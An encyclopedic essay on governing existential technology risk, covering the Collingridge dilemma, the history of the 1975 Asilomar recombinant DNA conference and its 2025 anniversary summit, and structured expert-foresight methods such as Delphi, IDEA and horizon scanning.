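# Expert foresight and deliberation in the governance of existential technology risk

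## The problem of governing a technology before its harms are known

Expert foresight is specialists' organised effort to identify and weigh a technology's hazards before they occur. Deliberation is discussion in which participants exchange reasons and may revise their views before making a recommendation. Since the 1970s, biologists and physicists have several times combined the two to decide whether, and with what safeguards, to continue experiments that some colleagues thought might endanger everyone. Others would instead halt such research, put it under a licensing authority, let the public decide, or let it run until there is evidence of harm. The dispute is sharpest over technologies that carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation, because nobody can simply try each method and see which works best.

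### Why trial and error fails

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved the word "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. His definition is slightly wider than the one above, covering any outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human extinction is the clearest case. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, since humanity could recover from either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion not completely clear, and asks whether a catastrophe depends on how things turn out or on how the prospects looked beforehand, and whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value.

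Societies have learned to manage most other dangers only after being harmed by them. This is true even of nuclear power, which people think of as a technology that allows no mistakes. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, trace many of the industry's present rules to the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and its safe operation to decades of trial and error. Engineers had set the height of Fukushima's seawall and the position of its emergency generators before construction began, but the consequences of those choices became clear only after the accident. Chernobyl, the worst of the three, killed roughly thirty-five people soon after the fire, with about 4,000 later cancer deaths projected, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. The toll was dreadful, but there were still investigators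 and regulators to learn from the accident, and several hundred other reactors to improve.

Bostrom calls the reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks because an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from it and recover. Past survival is also limited evidence of safety. Anyone able to count past human extinctions will find zero, however great the danger was, so a long period without catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for aircraft. Milder events sometimes help, as when astronomers learn something about the odds of large asteroid impacts from small ones, but Bostrom notes that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent at all. Nor can one expect markets to reduce these risks adequately, since a reduction benefits everybody, including those who paid nothing for it.

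### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known reason to doubt that foresight is possible. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time, because a technology is easiest to change before its effects are known and hard to change afterwards. He put the first point most concisely in the sentence "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," quoted in an essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

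Collingridge's example was the motor car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on non-renewable resources. These effects are now well known, but changing the car has become slow and expensive because so many other technologies depend on it.

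Collingridge did not think better prediction would solve this problem. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected at little cost, a property he called corrigibility. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, this involves keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and avoiding heavy fixed costs and long lead times. Collingridge also held that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

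Corrigibility fails as a remedy for existential risks, where it would matter most, because nobody can correct an extinction. The advice to avoid irreversible steps still applies, but following it requires some ability to predict which steps are irreversible. Croy raises a similar objection for ordinary technologies. Corrigibility costs money, and how much to spend on it depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. Croy also doubts that knowledge is ever simply absent or present. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

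Later experience partly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but less severe than its starkest statements suggest. Regulators have coped fairly well when a new machine does harm by a known mechanism, such as emitting a familiar pollutant. They had much more trouble when the mechanism was new, as with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were thought harmless until chemists discovered that they were destroying the ozone layer. Existential hazards that arise in scientific research are about as poorly understood as hazards can be, but control over them is unusually strong, because research depends on public funds and reviewed proposals, and researchers form small, close-knit communities. If that is right, it is better to intervene while a technology is still in the laboratory than after it reaches the market.

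Artificial intelligence fits this pattern less well. The same article puts it among the weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities and rules easily miss the ones they are meant to cover. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) adds that the social risks of AI systems are hard to forecast until the systems are widely used, while it is difficult for laws that take years to pass to keep up.

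### Identifying, estimating and deciding

People arguing about whether "the experts got it right" often confuse three tasks. Hazard identification is finding a way a technology could do harm. Estimation is judging how probable that harm is. Decision is choosing whether to proceed, add safeguards, delay or stop. Regulators have long made a similar distinction. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) recommended that American agencies separate the scientific assessment of risks from policy decisions about managing them.

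The first atomic test shows why it is useful to distinguish between identifying a hazard, estimating its probability and deciding whether to proceed. Before the test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The hazard they identified turned out to be physically impossible. Bostrom nevertheless counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on the probabilities they can justify at the time, and the probability was not zero given what was then known. Someone could think the estimate was sound and the decision to test reckless, or the reverse.

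Experts identified the hazard of leaded petrol, but the decision went against them. The European Environment Agency recounts in its series *Late lessons from early warnings* that many experts at a 1925 hearing in the United States warned that lead in petrol would probably damage health. An equally effective alcohol additive was available, and experts had judged it cleaner. The country chose lead anyway and exported that choice to the rest of the world. Estimates of the risk then went wrong as well, because industry and the scientists it sponsored produced nearly all the research for several decades. Genus and Stirling mention that one leading authority of the 1930s so dominated the field that his findings set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

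Experts contribute most by identifying hazards. In the 1970s, the atmospheric chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorine from CFCs would break down ozone in the stratosphere, which common sense could not have revealed. But experts cannot foresee every hazard. The first of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* is to acknowledge ignorance (hazards that nobody has thought of) as well as uncertainty (hazards whose odds are unclear) and risk. Bostrom's list of ways in which humanity might end includes an entry for "something unforeseen".

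The risk of an unprecedented event is harder to estimate than a familiar risk such as an air accident, because specialists have to rely on theory, analogy and personal judgement instead of accident rates. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how some physicists feared that collisions in new particle accelerators might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Comparisons with better-known processes gave at best very weak upper limits on the probability. The accelerators ran without disaster, which the article says could mean either that the experts had managed the risk well or that humanity took a perilous step and was lucky. The outcome alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

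Experts have a smaller but essential part in the decision itself. They can judge whether a safeguard would work and what research it would impede. Whether a possible vaccine is worth a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic is a question about values, on which a virologist has no special authority and in which she may have a stake. Collingridge thought that experts tend to be too optimistic and to serve the organisations that commission their work. Technical judgements and value judgements are not entirely separate, however, since anyone who calls the evidence for a hazard "sufficient" has already taken some view of how bad it would be to be wrong.

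Two frameworks try to build this work into the whole life of a technology, though neither includes a rule for when to stop. Ojanen and colleagues, following the political scientist David Guston, describe anticipatory governance as the capacity of institutions to manage an emerging technology while intervention can still be effective. Verma and Williams give it five components: hindsight (the history of the technology and its nearest analogues), insight (the aims and biases of those who seek to govern it), topsight (its connections with other technologies and their rules), prescience (attention to weak signals of what may be possible) and engagement (the hopes and fears of different publics). Genus and Stirling summarise responsible innovation, which the European Union made a theme of its research funding, in four dimensions: researchers and funders should explore possible effects without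 claiming to predict them, listen to a wide range of people, reflect on their own purposes, and change course in response. They worry that in practice more effort goes into how to carry out an innovation already under way than into whether another would be better.

### False alarms and missed hazards

Any such rule will sometimes lead people to act against a danger that turns out not to require action (a false alarm) or fail to act against a real one (a missed hazard). The European Environment Agency uses these categories more narrowly, for regulation, and defines missed hazards as cases where early warnings existed but no preventive action followed.

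Failing to act on a real hazard can be worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The expected loss from inaction is *p* × *L*, so precaution is better on average whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If *L* is twice *C*, the hazard has to be more likely than not. If *L* is a million times *C*, any probability above one in a million is enough. Counting the welfare of future generations makes *L* larger, by an amount that depends, as Bostrom says, on how far one discounts future benefits.

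The formula leaves out irreversibility. After a false alarm, researchers can usually resume the work, having lost time and whatever benefits it would have brought in the meantime, but a missed existential hazard leaves no later chance to decide better. Delay therefore has additional value, provided that somebody uses it to find out whether the danger is real. Smaller harms can also be irreversible. The European Environment Agency observes that so many years passed between exposure and effect with asbestos and CFCs that decades of unstoppable damage were already on the way before anyone could act.

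But if *L* is large enough, the argument justifies almost any precaution against almost any danger that someone can describe, because hardly anyone will put the probability at exactly zero. It also assumes that the precaution is safe. Bostrom himself says that the genetic techniques that might one day produce a doomsday virus will also lead to better cures and vaccines. If a false alarm delays a vaccine, the harm is irreversible for those who die without it. The unequal stakes support a lower threshold of evidence for grave and permanent harms, but they don't determine how low it should be.

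The historical record does not show how often regulators miss real hazards or how often they act on false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report the common claim that widespread precaution would produce a great many false alarms. Most of the cases in the European reports are missed hazards, but a series about late lessons from early warnings will naturally collect such cases, so their number does not show how often regulators miss hazards.

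### Five positions and the questions that divide them

These difficulties have led to five positions on what to do. Advocates of self-governance want researchers to set and largely enforce their own rules, as at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Where possible, these rules would draw on structured foresight, which turns expert judgement into scores, rankings and probabilities. Advocates of moratoria would halt a defined kind of work for a set time or until stated conditions are met, often citing the precautionary principle that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Advocates of licensing would require a legal authority to approve a dangerous activity before it begins. Advocates of public deliberation hold that those who would bear a risk should have a say in whether to run it, and *Democratising Risk* also calls for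 democracy in the study of existential risk itself. Advocates of waiting for evidence would leave research unrestricted until there is some sign of actual harm, because they believe that most feared hazards never materialise and that restrictions also harm people.

These positions differ on values, but also on several cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. There is at least some evidence on these cruxes. The most basic is whether experts can foresee hazards at all. Self-governance depends heavily on their ability to do so, as does any moratorium or licence that covers only the dangerous work. If they cannot, the case for waiting would be stronger. A related question is whether debate improves judgement or only brings people to agree, which matters as much to a citizens' assembly as to a panel of virologists.

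Another open question is whether funders and scientists can steer research away from its most dangerous branches without a ban. If they can, a moratorium is more restrictive than necessary. The case for licensing depends partly on whether voluntary limits hold once a rival stands to gain by ignoring them. If they do, a legal prohibition would be largely unnecessary. Finally, people disagree about whether expert warnings cause panic. If they do, specialists have some reason to deliberate in private, and if they don't, one of the main excuses for excluding the public disappears.

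## Self-governance by scientists and the 1975 Asilomar conference

The best argument for letting researchers govern themselves is that they can act sooner than anyone else. Scientists know about a new experiment before any official does, often while it is still a plan, and they can postpone it the same day. Legislatures take years to act, so in the first months of a new technique the realistic alternative to control by scientists is no control at all. Researchers also know which safeguards are workable, and they are more likely to follow rules written by respected colleagues. If a fear turns out to be exaggerated, they can relax a guideline at their next meeting, whereas a law may long outlast the evidence for it. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, quotes Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), who opposed legislation on gene splicing in 1976 because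 she expected the rules to change as knowledge grew and thought a statute would be too inflexible.

Advocates of self-governance usually cite the history of recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced from different organisms. Between 1971 and 1975, before any legislature had acted, biologists noticed a possible hazard in their own work, halted part of it and wrote rules for resuming it.

### From a telephone call to a moratorium

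In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry foreign genes into animal cells. He also suggested that his graduate student Janet Mertz test whether the virus's genes would work inside *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes cultured human cells look like tumour cells. If bacteria carrying its genes escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might conceivably cause cancer.

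Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on the staff, was so alarmed that he telephoned Berg. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, dates the call to 28 June 1971. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted colleagues and in the autumn told his group to postpone the bacterial part of the work. The group built a hybrid of SV40 and bacterial DNA in 1972 but did not put it into *E. coli*.

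Pollack had no authority over Berg, and no law covered the experiment, but Pollack's objection was enough to stop it, three years before anyone wrote a general rule. Informal pressure did not always work so well. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had made hybrids of SV40 with viruses that cause respiratory infections, and was reluctant to send them to laboratories that would not take precautions. Fredrickson relates that James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand over samples. The NIH eventually let Lewis require recipients to sign an agreement about the hazards, but some researchers did not comply with it.

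Until 1972 only a few specialists could splice DNA. That year Mertz and a colleague found that a newly isolated enzyme cut DNA to leave "sticky" ends, which would join to those of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Berg said later that splicing had become easy enough for a high-school class. David Baltimore, a virologist who helped to organise the later conference, told Grace that he knew of nobody who had predicted this. The scientists therefore did not foresee the technique, but once they had it, they thought about what it might do before they used it widely.

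Scientists began to address the risks of recombinant DNA publicly in June 1973, at a Gordon Research Conference, one of a series of informal meetings where specialists discuss unpublished work. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Two researchers in the audience asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, in about half an hour, the participants who were still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine to set up a committee. A smaller majority wanted to publish the request, and it appeared in *Science* that September.

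The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, which met for a single day in April 1974. Some of its members thought a moratorium would infringe scientists' right to choose their own experiments, and there was hardly any precedent for one. The closest, according to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, was an agreement among physicists in 1940 to keep their nuclear results out of print so as not to help Germany and its allies. On 18 July 1974 Berg's committee nevertheless asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

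- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that those bacteria did not already have;
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The members could not agree on experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, a much larger category, so they asked colleagues only to weigh these carefully. Grace notes that the members kept the list short partly to improve the chance that others would accept it. They also asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

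### Four days in February 1975

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until it was over. Berg himself chose the scientists from those active in the field, and critics later objected that he had left out the public.

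Three working groups had drafted proposals, one each on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. The plasmid group's long and cautious report drew objections on the second day. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, feared that its recommendations would become legislation. Watson had signed the July letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without elaborate restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone present believed the work carried absolutely no hazard.

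Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked the members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that could cause an epidemic. They had to admit that they had too little. The case for self-governance was weak here because molecular biologists knew the technique before anybody else, but bacteriologists and epidemiologists had the expertise to judge whether an altered bacterium could spread through a population. Many newcomers to the field had trained as biochemists and had never learned how to avoid infecting themselves.

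On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained what might happen to scientists whose experiments injured someone. One lawyer suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over the rules. Berg recalled that some of his colleagues blanched, and Fredrickson writes that the session made the scientists more determined to settle the rules themselves. The threat of compulsory regulation was therefore one reason they agreed on voluntary rules.

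The organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight and presented it on the last morning. They had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose. But when Brenner proposed a test of opinion, a large majority agreed that work should resume with appropriate safeguards. At noon Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement, and only four or five people opposed it. They included Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, whose own research had helped to start the controversy. Fredrickson also names Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Cohen objected that he could not support a text whose final wording he had not seen, and the organisers did edit it further after the vote.

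The lopsided result may understate how much disagreement there was. Cohen said afterwards that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, and Boyer remembered the week as a nightmare of accusations and shouting. But the organisers had expected to lose, which suggests that they had not arranged the outcome in advance.

### Matching safeguards to risk

Berg recalled that the deadlock broke with a proposal to estimate the risk of each type of experiment and make the precautions stricter as the risk rose. People could agree that some experiments were more worrying than others, even if they would never have agreed on whether recombinant DNA was "safe". The plasmid group had proposed estimating how dangerous an experiment might be, matching the level of containment to that estimate, and forbidding any experiment in which the escape of even a few organisms would be hazardous. Peterson reproduces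 the group's six classes, summarised below.

| Class | State of knowledge about the hazard | Likely effect of the added DNA |
|---|---|---|
| I | Known to be insignificant | Organisms already exchange such genes in nature |
| II | Can be reasonably assessed; expected to be minimal | Organisms already exchange such genes in nature |
| III | Usually not wholly predictable | No significant increase in ability to cause disease or change in ecological role; infections remain treatable |
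| IV | Usually unknown | Could significantly change the recipient's ability to cause disease or its ecological role |
| V | Usually unknown | Could severely change either of these |
| VI | Judged potentially so severe that nobody should do the experiment at present | |

Containment could be physical or biological. Physical containment keeps organisms in the laboratory with ventilation systems, sealed cabinets and careful handling. Biological containment, which Brenner championed at the meeting, uses bacteria, viruses and plasmids that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Researchers usually disable a gene so that the bacterium depends on a nutrient that only the laboratory supplies. If the two protections are independent, their failure rates multiply. For example, if one culture in a thousand escapes and one escaped culture in a thousand survives, one in a million becomes established outside.

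Berg's cancelled experiment shows how the grading worked. He had planned to join DNA from the tumour virus SV40 to other DNA and insert the combined DNA into *E. coli*, which the July 1974 moratorium ruled out. The experiment would probably belong in class IV or V on the plasmid group's scale, because nobody in 1975 knew what tumour-virus genes would do in a gut bacterium. The choice between the two classes would depend on how severe one judged the possible change to be. The group working on higher organisms added a rule of thumb that a hybrid is at least as hazardous as its most hazardous component. By that rule, Berg would have had to handle his bacteria at least as carefully as SV40 itself.

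The animal virus group adopted the low, moderate and high levels of physical containment that the National Cancer Institute already used for work with tumour viruses. Most hybrids containing animal-virus genes, and so presumably Berg's, would need moderate containment. Low containment would have been enough if he had used only a purified piece of viral DNA with no link to disease, while a highly pathogenic virus would have required high containment. Lewis, the only dissenter in the group, wanted all such experiments to wait until there were safer carriers for the genes. A day later the group unanimously endorsed biological as well as physical containment. An experiment that had been off limits for seven months could therefore go ahead in a suitable laboratory, preferably with a weakened host.

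The conference as a whole recommended four levels of precaution and a class of experiments to defer, some of which were already feasible. These levels looked more precise than the available knowledge justified. The group on higher organisms put all "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up an organism's entire DNA and insert the fragments at random, in the highest of its three main hazard levels. This dismayed scientists who had no access to the few high-containment laboratories. Fredrickson calls the matching of hazards to containment arbitrary and adds that the experiments that seemed most dangerous were often the ones that could have shown whether the danger was real.

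The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In practice, scientists wrote the guidelines that followed and the NIH enforced them through its funding. Breaking them was not an offence, but a scientist's institution could lose its NIH money, and since the NIH paid for most of this research, almost every academic biologist had to comply. According to Grace, companies that took no NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily, often more rigorously than universities did, because they feared public disapproval and could afford better facilities. Federal regulations never replaced the guidelines, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban.

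The NIH also loosened the rules, as the advocates of self-governance had promised. In 1977 another scientific meeting concluded that there was no serious risk of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. The NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and has since amended them nearly thirty times. By 2015 they placed few constraints on ordinary recombinant DNA research. Still, the first substantial relaxation came nearly four years after the conference, and Watson complained that he had spent a couple of those years thinking about regulations instead of science.

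### Whether it would have worked against a real danger

Katja Grace wrote her case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), to see what people preparing for AI could learn from Asilomar. She concludes that scientists universally observed the moratorium, including those who disagreed with it. Her main source is Berg, who was not neutral, but she found no reported violation. The moratorium was also easy to observe in some respects, because it lasted only about seven months and, as Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, only a handful of laboratories in the world could then do the work.

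The feared hazards turned out to be almost non-existent. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. In hindsight Asilomar was a false alarm, and Watson came to regard it as a mistake. But the organisers had never claimed that disaster was likely. Berg told Grace that most members of his committee privately believed there was little or no risk, but that none of them would have put it at zero. Because a disaster would have been far worse than a delay, even a small risk could justify a precaution that did so little harm. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged that the technique had no practical application yet. The pause therefore held up research without depriving any patient of an existing treatment. Berg concluded that the organisers had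 overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be careful while they had no data.

Because the danger was not real, nothing ever tested the safeguards. One of them, disabling the bacteria, was weaker than its designers in the 1970s thought. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, and his colleagues later mixed disabled strains of *E. coli* with ordinary *E. coli* that they had broken open. The disabled bacteria survived by taking from the dead cells the nutrients they could not make themselves. Wild *E. coli* live and die in guts and sewers, where an escaped laboratory strain would probably end up, so the two layers of containment would have given less protection together than calculated above.

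Grace raises a more fundamental problem with precautions that only make accidents less frequent. Suppose that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. If each escape gives some people a brief stomach ache, the precautions prevent half the harm. But if a single escape is enough to destroy civilisation, they only extend the average wait for the catastrophe from one month to two. Extending it to a century would require cutting escapes by a factor of 1,200. Containment like that agreed at Asilomar makes sense for harms that a society can survive and learn from. For an existential risk, the class of experiments that the conference deferred matters more, because the only adequate protection may be not to do the experiment at all.

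It is unclear whether the scientists at Asilomar would have deferred a large part of their field if it had looked truly dangerous. They did forbid a few experiments, but many of them wanted to resume their research and keep the government out, and a significant minority held that nobody should ever constrain science. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake. This bias is a serious problem for self-governance, which depends on the judgement of the people with the most to lose from a halt.

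Some benefits of Asilomar did not depend on whether the hazard was real. Before the conference, biochemists commonly sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth and poured gallons of bacteria down the sink, which horrified colleagues who had worked with dangerous microbes. The guidelines required them to learn safer habits, which also protect people from natural pathogens. Berg believed that the scientists' openness had also earned them public trust.

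### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the conference by telling participants that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of human beings. He thought that debates about altering people involved so many questions of values and politics that they would obscure the technical discussion of laboratory hazards. The organisers also felt unqualified to settle moral questions for everyone else, and Berg and Singer later explained that time was short and the applications were speculative and far off. Weapons seemed to be beyond the scientists' control, and many people thought that the recent Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with them. One working group disagreed, writing that military uses might be the greatest hazard of all and calling for a treaty to prohibit them.

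These reasons had merit. Baltimore and Berg both believed that the conference succeeded because it kept to questions that scientists could answer, and the participants probably could not have agreed on the ethics of changing human heredity before the conference ended. But the exclusion of weapons looks much worse now. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer weapons. The meeting had addressed accidents but left out deliberate misuse, the danger that was actually developing. Self-governance relies on researchers telling one another what they are doing, so it was poorly suited to dealing with this danger.

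The participants gave little thought to the distant future. Grace looked for evidence that they had prepared for risks more than fifteen years away and found almost none. Baltimore recalled that they spent little time even on dangers more than five years away, because they were busy with what was already possible. They expected the risks to look smaller as knowledge grew, and planned to review the rules regularly instead. Regular review suits hazards that become visible gradually, and it worked for recombinant DNA, but it is less useful for a technology that may be hard to restrain by the time its dangers are clear.

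### The 2025 anniversary summit

Scientists facing a new technology have often asked whether they need another Asilomar, and a panel of AI researchers met at the same site in 2009. In February 2025, the historian Luis Campos of Rice University and the bioengineer Drew Endy of Stanford, with the Science History Institute in Philadelphia, held an anniversary summit there, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Campos told the audience that people remember the 1975 meeting in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsible self-governance, as a needless disruption of good science, and as an elite's attempt to escape regulation.

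The summit's organisers tried to include a wider range of people and topics than the original conference had. About 300 people came from six continents, including policymakers, social scientists, artists, activists and members of Indigenous communities, and a fifth of the participants were early-career researchers. This time the programme included weapons from the start. Its five themes were pathogens and biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into bodies and the environment, and the future of biotechnology in society.

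The meeting covered too many subjects for a single vote like the one in 1975. Participants instead drafted statements and revised them online for about three months after the meeting. They called these "entreaties", meaning earnest requests for consideration, so that people could sign without agreeing with every word. The organisers published an entreaty if at least 10 per cent of the attendees, or about 30 people, signed it as authors or supporters. Twenty-seven met this threshold and are now in Rice University's archive, according to the university's announcement, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

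The 27 entreaties vary a good deal. One condemns biological weapons, another concerns mirror life, and a third proposes ways to assess the hazards of releasing organisms into the environment. The entreaty on AI and biotechnology proposes graded levels of access to data, modelled on the containment levels used in laboratories. Cobb, who took part in the summit, observes that the more specific texts are implicitly addressed to leading scientists, funders and governments, while the broader ones are aimed mainly at like-minded researchers and activists. Publication required support from only 30 people out of 300, which is evidence that an idea had a following but little evidence of what the other 270 thought of it. In 1975 the NIH could apply a single agreed text the next day, but nobody could do that with 27 documents of such different kinds.

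A case raised in the discussions shows how much has changed since only a few laboratories could splice DNA. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that can generate genetic sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data as a precaution. According to Rice University, within a month of the model's publication a user had restored the missing data and posted the altered version online. The people who agreed to precautions at Asilomar in 1975 included nearly everyone able to do the experiments, whereas Evo 2's developers could not hold anyone else to their precaution.

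Even at this much broader meeting, Cobb reports, participants did not discuss gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, or the genetic modification of human embryos. They also said little about "gain of function" experiments, in which virologists investigate how dangerous a natural virus could become. This time nobody had ruled the subjects out. The organisers had expressly raised gain of function research, and critics of gene drives were among the guests.

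## Structured foresight through surveys, horizon scans and forecasting

The scientists at Asilomar voted by a show of hands, which may have kept some dissenters quiet. Nobody expressed the organisers' private doubts about the danger as a number that could be compared with later events. Researchers who study expert judgement see these as common faults of meetings, which a better procedure can reduce. They would question the experts separately, keep the answers anonymous, ask for probabilities instead of adjectives, combine them by a rule, and check them against what happens.

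The psychologist Philip Tetlock is the best-known advocate of checking experts' forecasts against outcomes. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) did this for about two decades of forecasts by political specialists, and found that many did little better than chance. He and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute now apply similar methods to catastrophic risks. Eminence is not much help in choosing whom to ask, since publication records and years of experience were poor predictors of accuracy in research cited by *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026). *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports that expert estimates in natural resource management often come from informal and largely untested procedures, despite evidence that structure improves them. *Mathematically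 aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) argues that expert judgements should be collected as carefully as data because people use them in the same way.

### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, an organiser sends every member of a panel the same questions, and the members answer alone. The organiser then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and members may revise their answers. After one or more further rounds, the organiser combines the final answers. Because the summary is anonymous, junior researchers can contradict senior ones without repercussions, and members can change their minds without the rest of the panel knowing.

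Panels often use the Delphi method when other evidence is scarce. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, for example, used it to explore possible biological threats. Critics object that the method lends unjustified confidence to subjective judgements. Its record is hard to assess because organisers apply it inconsistently. However, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, mention a long-range Delphi study of the health sector that proved accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

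Written summaries are also a thin substitute for argument. The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, puts a conversation between two private estimates:

1. Each expert researches the question alone and gives an anonymous estimate with reasons.
2. The experts see a plot of everyone's estimates, discuss why they differ, and consider reasons why the opposite might be true.
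3. Each expert makes a second anonymous estimate.
4. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion in IDEA is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and participants don't have to agree at the end. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* explains that the Sheffield protocol instead has the group talk until it reaches a consensus.

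For an uncertain quantity, Jiang and colleagues recommend asking each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence (from 50 to 100 per cent) that the truth lies between the two limits. They suggest practising on the temperature at noon tomorrow. The limits make sense for a temperature, but the meaning of "highest plausible probability" is less clear for a one-off event. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and report that many researchers defend the limits mainly as a way to make people think harder about their best estimate.

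### How a horizon scan works

Delphi and IDEA usually start with an existing question. A horizon scan is used earlier, to identify hazards. It is a structured search for emerging issues, which a panel scores and ranks. The Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland and his colleagues developed the procedure, and *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm et al., 2017) applied it to biotechnology.

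The 27 participants, from Britain and the United States, each submitted two to five issues. Very broad topics tend to score well but are uninformative, so the organisers circulated an example framed at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research" (research that can both benefit and harm humanity) was too broad, a single symposium about pausing gain-of-function experiments was too narrow, and the changing regulation of those experiments was about right.

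After merging duplicates, the organisers had 70 issues. Participants scored each one from 1 to 1,000 for its suitability, a mixture of plausibility, novelty and likely effect on society. People use scales differently, so the organisers converted every score into a Z score by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores spread. For example, if a generous scorer averages 850 with a standard deviation of 50, and a harsh one averages 400 with a standard deviation of 200, then a 900 from the generous scorer and a 600 from the harsh one both become a Z score of +1.

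The panel took 34 issues forward, including two that participants had saved from elimination. Two or three people investigated each issue, generally people who had not proposed it and did not specialise in it. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the participants discussed each issue and scored it again in private. After a few adjustments, the 20 highest-scoring issues made up the published list, which included human genome editing, gene drives and the use of engineered organisms to make illegal drugs.

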